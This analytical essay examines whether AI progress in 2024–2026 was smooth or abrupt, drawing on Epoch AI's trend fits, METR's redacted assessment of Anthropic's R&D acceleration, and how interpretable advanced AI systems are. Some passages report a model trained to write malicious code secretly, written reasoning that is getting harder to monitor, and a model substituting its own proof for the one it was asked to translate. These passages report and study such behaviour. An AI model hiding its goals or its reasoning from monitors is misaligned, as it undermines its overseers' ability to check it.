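Scoring only perfect answers can make smooth progress look sudden, but people sometimes need perfect answers. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all be right, and errors in different steps are independent. If a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, its chance of completing the task is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. At 95 percent accuracy per step, it is about 60 percent. Per-step accuracy has risen by less than a fifth, but the model completes more than five times as many tasks.

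The effect is stronger for longer tasks. The table shows what happens if the error rate on each step halves every year.

| Year | Accuracy on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 35% | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 94% | 53% |

The error rate falls at the same pace throughout. But anyone who tested only 100-step tasks would see a success rate near zero for two years and then a rapid rise to more than half. Someone who tracked the error rate on single steps could have calculated the whole table in advance, just as someone tracking rockets could have predicted the missile record.

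Small changes to how people use a model can have the same effect. Suppose the model is unchanged and still gets each step right 80 percent of the time, but a program now checks each step and lets the model retry a failed step once. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, accuracy per step rises to 96 percent, and the success rate on the ten-step task rises from 11 to about 66 percent.

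Real models don't make errors independently. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave language models long tasks and supplied the necessary knowledge and plans, so the models only had to carry out the steps. They confirmed that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish, but also found that models made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, while models that reasoned at length before answering were much less affected. A new training method that fixed such a weakness could therefore make long tasks possible suddenly, even if scores on short tasks hardly changed.

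How sudden progress seems also depends on who is using the system. AI Impacts points out that people can often combine a new technology with their own work long before it can replace them. If a model does a ten-step task with 80 percent accuracy per step, a person who checks the work has to correct two steps on average. At 95 percent, they correct one step in every two tasks, so the model has gradually become more helpful to them. But a company that wants to run the task overnight with nobody checking may find the model useless at 80 percent accuracy, when it gets the whole task right 11 percent of the time, and still too unreliable at 95 percent, when it succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the company needs nine successes in ten, the model has to get each step right about 99 percent of the time. The company might ignore years of steady improvement and then automate the whole job within a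 few months of the model reaching that level.

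## Does the record up to late 2026 show steady growth, acceleration or a break?

AI progress sped up in 2024, when several developers began training models to reason at length before answering. A second acceleration seems to have started at Anthropic in late 2025, but much of the evidence for it is secret. There may also have been one jump, equal to about five months of progress. The leading systems have been language models throughout, so there has been no change of kind. Ord showed that a finite record can't by itself settle whether growth is singular.

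### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures of capability. The first two were the ECI and METR's time horizon, which here means the length of task that a model completes half the time. The third combined several math benchmarks. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

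To put math questions of different difficulty on one scale, Epoch AI assumed that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the measure and t is time.

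| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can change in level and slope when reasoning models arrive |
| Line with at most one bend | Chosen automatically | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by a constant amount each year |
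| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, more steeply for larger p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

For time horizons, y is the logarithm of task length, so a straight line means task length grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means it grows double-exponentially.

A flexible curve usually fits old data better than a straight line does, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence for a curve. Epoch AI therefore tested how well each curve predicted later data. It fitted the curves to the models released up to a certain date, predicted the next six months, and measured the error. Then it added one more model and repeated this. It also checked whether leaving out a single model would change which curve predicted best, and prepared the data in four ways, partly because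 more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

Epoch AI found strong evidence on every measure except WeirdML that progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. The two separate lines did best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. This combines a jump with an acceleration, as Grace found in superconductors and most other trends whose growth rate changed. On any one measure, though, several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. Two straight lines and a steep curve may give similar forecasts for the next six months but very different ones for the next five years.

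It's also unclear which change caused the speed-up, because developers made three within a few months. They did much more reinforcement learning (training on scored answers), had models write out their reasoning, and gave them more computing power while they answered.

Progress on WeirdML followed a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained their models for WeirdML's restricted conditions. It also notes that the benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Abilities that are harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

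### The index, task lengths and revenue

Epoch AI dates the faster trend on the ECI to early 2024. Many people were saying at the time that larger training runs had hit a wall, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Since early 2024, the best score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year on Epoch AI's figures. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. So among released models from all developers, the ECI shows one acceleration and then a fairly steady climb.

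A steady climb on this index is still fast, since 15 points a year corresponds to a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency every year.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. In January, METR itself estimated a doubling time of 89 days (about three months) for the period since 2024, and later estimates by others were closer to four months.

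The post predicts that this pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power. Shifting the budget toward reinforcement learning can accelerate growth only temporarily. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent of a training budget that triples every year, raising its share to 10 percent within a year gives it 30 times as much computing power. Once its share is 50 percent, its computing power can grow at most sixfold in a year, by taking the whole budget, and after that it can only triple each year along with the budget.

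METR's tasks can't easily show whether that has happened, because they are no longer hard enough to measure the best models. The longest takes a person about 30 hours, and METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable.

Revenue is a different kind of evidence from test scores, because customers pay for usefulness and developers can't train models for revenue as they can for a test. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and when two companies grow at different constant rates, their total accelerates as the faster one becomes a larger part of it. If one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows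 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, and its annual growth can never exceed tenfold.

### How big a jump was Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and was much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic sized the improvement on the AECI, its own version of the ECI. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the document that reports its tests of that model, it fitted a straight line to eight earlier models, ending with Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The jump is therefore

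5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years

or about five months of progress at the old rate. That is far below the ten-year minimum in the AI Impacts study.

Two months had also passed since Opus 4.6. If that model was on the trend line, Anthropic made about seven months' progress in those two months. Todd reads Anthropic's chart as showing six months' progress, while another analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, gives its estimate in the title.

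Todd thought AI assistance was an unlikely explanation. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from it, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated a 1.6-fold gain. Todd reckoned that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times, because research also needs computing power. At that rate, Anthropic would have made 2.4 months' progress in two months.

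A larger training run seemed more likely to him. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's other leading models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company that suddenly spends much more on training gets some of its future progress early, but can't keep increasing its spending that fast. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation, because it came out after Mythos Preview and was only about one point above the old line, within the margin of error. A discovery that improved all of Anthropic's models equally should have lifted Opus 4.7 too.

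Anthropic may also have been catching up. Outside analysts converted Mythos Preview's score to the ECI scale and got about 161, roughly on the trend for the industry as a whole. That score could still be far above Anthropic's own trend because Anthropic had been behind on this index.

Todd proposed a check using METR's tasks. If Mythos Preview was as far ahead on them as on the AECI, it should complete six-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. METR later estimated about three hours, which is half of what Todd's extrapolation implied but three times the one hour he gives for Opus 4.6.

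### Zero to 60 percent on a new test

The rise in AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 looks much more like a break. The ARC Prize Foundation released this benchmark, whose environments people can all solve, in March 2026. The best AI model at the time scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

Epoch AI's formula for math questions can also help interpret these scores. If all the questions were equally difficult and a were 1, a model's ability relative to the test would be the logarithm of its odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)).

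| Date in 2026 | Best score | Ability relative to the test |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | 62.7% | 0.5 |

By this calculation, ability rose by about 1.1 a month until July and about 1.0 a month afterward. Three scores from two companies can't establish a steady trend, and a real test has questions of varying difficulty. But a score can evidently rise from almost nothing to well over half without the underlying ability accelerating.

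New benchmarks are especially likely to produce such curves, because their designers choose tasks that current models fail. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models usually soon get nearly everything right, and researchers then write a harder test whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Without comparable scores, nobody can draw the long trend line needed to convert a sudden rise into years of progress. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that models can now do something they couldn't do in March, but it can't show whether they learned it sooner than they would have at the earlier pace of progress.

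Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Someone who compared the March score with 99.9 percent would attribute the effect of the different harness to the model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

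The main evidence for a second acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

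METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On the AECI, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the ECI's conversion from points to efficiency also holds for the AECI, the earlier rate of 13.6 points a year corresponds to roughly an eightfold annual gain in efficiency, and the newer rate to about a 50-fold gain.

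Most of METR's comparison period comes after the 2024 speed-up, so if both findings are right, Anthropic has accelerated twice. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the second acceleration would be a return to normal.

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. That figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. It may also be lower because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the lower figure would be misleading.

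METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This weakens the explanation Todd favoured for Mythos Preview, at least for the year as a whole. It doesn't fully rebut sceptics' argument about Anthropic's spending on computing, because the company also needs chips to run experiments and AI agents.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. It called this judgment very uncertain. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, so on that estimate AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Researchers told METR that AI was mainly assisting them and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but they saw early signs that it soon might.

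Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, the estimate with Claude Mythos 5 had been about half that. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's speed isn't the company's. Still, the 12-fold and twofold figures could both be right. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the whole would go about twice as fast.

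METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas, and found no significant ones. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more information.

### What Anthropic published and what it removed

Anthropic had already said in its public risk report of August that AI had clearly sped up its research, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. It judged that the public version "overall understates the level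 of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Described in |
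|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public risk report, August | Below 2 | Brinsa |
| METR, from an indicator in the private risk report | 1.97 | Brinsa |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Infobae |
| METR, AECI including unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Bot Mutiny |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |

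The figures in the table don't all measure the same thing. The August statement was about how much AI speeds up research, while METR's AECI figure is the growth in scores from all causes. But they all indicate that Anthropic has sped up, and only the upper end of METR's interval is above two.

Readers can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR could disclose only that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed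 their work.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that describing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

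His reason for secrecy is plausible, but the secrecy leaves the public with little more than METR's word. METR has a record of careful measurement and found results that were awkward for its host. But it depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of it.

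### Models that nobody outside can use

Part of the disagreement about acceleration comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR's AECI estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it includes newer internal models. Three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone who looks only at released models could see a step at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace.

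Smooth progress can look like a jump when a laboratory changes how long it withholds its models. Suppose a laboratory gains one index point a month and always releases its models six months after training them, so its public scores rise by 12 points a year. If it then releases a model after only one month, that model will be five points above the public trend, even though progress inside the laboratory hasn't sped up. Anthropic's earlier trend was 13.6 points a year, so releasing a model five months sooner would be enough to put it 5.7 points above that trend, about the size of the Mythos Preview jump. This doesn't establish why Mythos Preview was ahead.

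Withholding can also hide a real acceleration. Suppose the laboratory doubles its pace to two points a month and releases nothing for a year. The public sees no progress, then a rise of 24 points where the old trend predicted 12. The extra 12 points look like a sudden jump of a year's progress at the old pace, although the laboratory passed through every level on the way.

Analysts who combine released and unreleased models have to date them all the same way. A laboratory might steadily gain 12 points a year and release each model four months after training ends. If analysts date its older models by release and its newest by the end of training, a year's progress appears to take eight months, and the pace appears to rise by half, from 12 points a year to 18.

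### Forecasts after the assessment

According to Mowshowitz, the assessment led many forecasters to expect automated AI research sooner. He thinks it puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By what he calls a naive extrapolation, AI systems may be less than a year from fully improving themselves. The result didn't surprise him, but Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

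Todd also became more confident that an intelligence explosion would come early. In the spring, he thought existing trends would lead to one in three to four years and that an acceleration could bring it within one or two. In November, Mowshowitz quoted him extrapolating that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. By Anthropic's measure, the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Those figures rest on ratings by the company's own models, and Claude may have taken over the easiest research tasks first.

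A sceptic can accept METR's figure and still reject the extrapolation. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's own warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade, and not extend to messier work. Epoch AI found the same limitation in its three accelerating measures. The acceleration also began only a year ago, so it could be a one-time gain from giving researchers better tools.

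Another year of scores could help distinguish a one-time gain from continuing acceleration. If Anthropic stays at 1.9 times its old pace, its AECI will rise by about 26 points in a year. If the pace steadily doubles again over that year, the rise will be about 37 points. The 11-point difference would be easy to see if the tests can still measure it, but METR notes that Anthropic's models already get nearly everything right on a growing number of tests.

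## What would it mean for a system to operate beyond human interpretability?

According to the break model, people would be unable to tell how the new systems reach their outputs. But nobody fully understands how ChatGPT reaches its outputs either, because reading the billions of numbers inside it doesn't reveal the rules it follows. If a system is beyond human interpretability whenever its internal workings are largely a mystery, AI passed that point years ago without a break.

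The phrase could also mean that people can't follow a system's explanations, can't make sense of its answers, or can't see why the answers are right. Today's systems differ widely in these respects.

### Four things people may fail to understand

A person can understand one part of what an AI system does and be lost on another:

- The internal computation is everything that happens inside the system between the input and the output.
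- The stated reasoning is the text in which the system describes how it reached its answer. People may be unable to read it, or they may read it easily and be misled because it doesn't match the internal computation.
- The output is the answer itself, such as a chess move, a computer program or a proof.
- The reason the output works is whatever makes the move strong, the program fast or the theorem true.

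People can understand how a system works and read its output without being able to explain the output, as chess endgame tables show. To build one, programmers list every possible position with only a few pieces left and work backwards from checkmate. Any programming student can follow the method, and the output is a single legal move. But some forced wins in these tables take more than 500 moves, and even grandmasters can't explain what most of those moves are for.

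With language models, the computation is usually the part that is hard to understand. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some parts of the model estimated the sum while others worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The answer was right and the explanation was easy to read, but it described a different calculation from the one the model had performed.

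The table compares these examples with a move by AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and a long mathematical proof from an AI model.

| Example | Internal computation | Stated reasoning | Output | Why the output works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame table | Clear | None | Clear | Often opaque |
| Claude adding 36 and 59 | Opaque until researchers traced it | Readable but inaccurate | Clear | Clear |
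| AlphaZero's move | Mostly opaque | None | Clear | Sometimes opaque, even to grandmasters |
| Long AI proof | Mostly opaque | Often unpublished | Hard to follow | Opaque to most readers |

A change of kind could still make systems harder to interpret if the new ones didn't reason in words. Their stated reasoning, and perhaps their output, would be less clear, though the internal computation was never clear.

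### What researchers can read inside a model

A language model processes text in layers. For each word or fragment of a word, it keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, which each layer updates in turn. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next word. The vectors in the middle are much harder to interpret than these scores because nothing in the model labels them.

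Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to translate the middle vectors into words, which they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how much a slight change in the vector there would change the final vectors, both at the same point in the text and later on. They average the results over a thousand prompts:

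J = average of (change in final vector / change in middle vector)

J is a large table of numbers. Multiplying a middle vector by J estimates the final vector it tends to lead to, and the model's last step turns this estimate into a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, the list reflects what the vector generally makes the model more likely to say, even if the model never says it in that particular text.

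The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done". The lens also showed that the model had detected a bug in code it was reading. For a model with a trained tendency to write malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick".

The model seems to use these representations when it reasons. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the part of its activity that the lens can read, it still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning. Anthropic did this work mainly on its own models, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download.

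In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that the model can express in a single word or word fragment. Its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and even in the layers where it works well, it misses most of what the model represents. The method also depends on a language model's output vocabulary. If a new kind of system had no vocabulary, researchers could still measure how its internal states affected its later behaviour, but they would need another way to put the results into words.

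Lindsey and colleagues used a different method for the addition problem. They built a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku that does much of the same work with simpler units, each of which responds to a recognisable theme. They traced which units influenced which, then suppressed the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether its answer changed as expected. The method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered only part of the computation. Researchers can now answer some specific questions about a model's internal computation, but they can't fully explain how a model produces even a short answer.

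### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, and it learned without seeing any human games. If superhuman systems have knowledge that people can't grasp, some of it should be in AlphaZero.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They represented each idea as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activations. To find one, they took AlphaZero's top-ranked line of play in a position and searched for the simplest direction that separated it from weaker lines in its search. They kept only ideas that contained information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples.

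Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four ideas, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same ideas. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The four players' scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58 percent, 25 to 42 percent, and 38 to 44 percent. Each player had 12 to 16 puzzles per round, and together they got 13 out of 52 right before studying AlphaZero's moves and 24 out of 52 afterward.

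In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where a pawn could attack it, then retreated it to the natural one. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, although the detour looks like a waste of time. In one variation, this weakness lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without it, White would be losing. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the move "clever".

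Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people lack, but none that they couldn't learn. The evidence that people could learn all of it is thin. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's help, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a later puzzle on the same idea. The researchers had also discarded ideas that another AI system couldn't learn, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. But the study is reasonable evidence that some machine knowledge is new to people and can be learned, at least by the best players in the world.

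### Checking a proof without understanding it

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. The model wrote them during an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, and they form 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

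OpenAI also supplied proofs for many of the results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, even if no person has read the proof. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, or about a third according to Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*.

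The rest depend on human readers. OpenAI wrote in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that the correctness of such research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. A day after the October release, it withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others.

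Understanding the results is a separate task. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release called the release a first step towards human understanding, in a statement that appears in Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

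Mathematicians had results that nobody fully understood long before AI. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, took many people many years and fills tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood it. In November 2026, the startup Axiom Math announced that AI had translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, and had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. The check makes the classification more certain, but doesn't by itself help anyone understand why it is true.

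A Lean check also covers less than it may seem to. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claimed that

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

This is false, since at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked Astra to translate the proof into Lean, but it wrote a correct proof instead, which Lean accepted. The theorem is true, but someone who read only the original argument would have learned a false factorisation.

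Bastounis and colleagues found less elementary mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. To establish one bound, the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five, which makes it slightly weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If they did, a mathematician could spend months mastering the paper without learning the proof the computer checked.

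People still have to understand the statement of the theorem. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians think it means, so a valid proof may not establish the result they intended.

Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that understanding is the real product of mathematics, and that theorems and proofs are only its residue. Understanding is also useful in practice, because someone who knows why a theorem holds can often see what would happen if one of its assumptions changed, while someone who has only a certificate that it holds has to ask for another proof.

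### Work that has no quick check

Chess and mathematics are unusual because people can check superhuman answers without being superhuman themselves. A player can test a move by letting a strong program play on from it, and the proof checker Lean can check a proof that no person could follow. Checking a program is less certain because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so a program can pass every test and still fail when a customer enters an unusual date.

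Checking an AI system's medical advice can take years. Suppose the system recommends an unfamiliar combination of drugs for a patient, who then recovers. The doctor doesn't know whether the patient would have recovered anyway. A clinical trial can show whether the drugs help the average patient, but only after many people have taken them, and it may reveal nothing about why they work.

A government that adopts an AI system's plan for reforming pensions can't rerun the decision to see what would have happened under a different plan, and many of the effects appear decades later. No later event settles whether a judge's sentence was fair. Even in mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can't determine whether a theorem is new or worth proving.

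Opaque reasoning does the most harm in work such as medicine, where people usually decide whether to accept advice by examining the reasons for it. A doctor who can neither check a system's recommendation nor follow the argument for it has little to go on except the system's past record.

The first AI outputs to exceed human understanding have come in fields with unusually good checks, which makes sense because AI has improved fastest on tasks that software can grade. If similar abilities spread to medicine or government, the checks won't automatically spread with them.

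### Does greater capability bring less interpretability?

More capable systems may be harder to understand partly because language may be a poor medium for their reasoning. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words and fragments, each one it writes can carry at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers holds 64,000 bits. A model that passed vectors from one step of its reasoning to the next could keep far more information, but people would have no text to read. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

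More capable systems may also use concepts that people have no words for. AlphaZero's ideas were partly like this, though the grandmasters could learn some of them from examples. A lens that translates vectors into an existing vocabulary could easily miss such a concept or give it a misleading name.

Even understandable outputs can accumulate faster than people can study them. Bañuelos (2026) reports in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that Constantin Kogler, a mathematician in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof found by GPT-6 Astra. Kogler considers their version much better than the one OpenAI published. At ten days each, the 372 families in OpenAI's release would take the two of them about ten years. OpenAI can use more computing power to produce results faster, but training another mathematician takes years.

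Capability and clarity are partly separate, and developers can train for both. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to solve simple math problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the solutions could become harder for people to follow. When they also rewarded solutions that a weaker model could check, people found them easier to check too, though the models lost some accuracy. Developers can therefore recover at least some clarity by giving up some performance, but they may be unwilling to do this if their competitors won't.

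Better AI can also help people read what AI produces. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare a lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean version, it found the discrepancy between four and five derivatives in under three and a half minutes. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in September 2026, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. *Unit* (2026), a paper about a new proof checker, describes how to organise a formal proof so that each idea and step has a named counterpart in the written version. People could then compare the two piece by piece, though the checker can't guarantee that they match.

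An AI system's explanation of another system may be wrong even when it is fluent, as Claude's account of its own addition method was. But people can test explanations without understanding the whole system. If someone claims that part of a model detects bugs in code, researchers can suppress that part and see whether the model starts to miss bugs. They can also check whether the explanation predicts what the model does with new programs.

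The record so far doesn't support a general rule that more capable systems are harder to interpret. GPT-3 usually answered without writing out any reasoning, while the much more capable models of 2026 write out long arguments before answering. Tools for reading models' internal computation have also improved from almost nothing. The claim is most convincing for outputs and why they work, because a system that solves harder problems will sometimes produce solutions that are harder to learn. How readable its reasoning is depends more on how developers choose to build and train it.

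### When is it reasonable to rely on an unexplained system?

Philosophers had already discussed this problem for computer simulations. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything about it that matters for judging its results. He called it essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of this.

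Some of AlphaZero's ideas became less opaque to the grandmasters after their lessons, so those ideas can't have been essentially opaque to them. If the break model predicts only that people won't understand new systems at first, it describes a familiar situation. To set the new systems apart, it would have to predict that people could never understand them.

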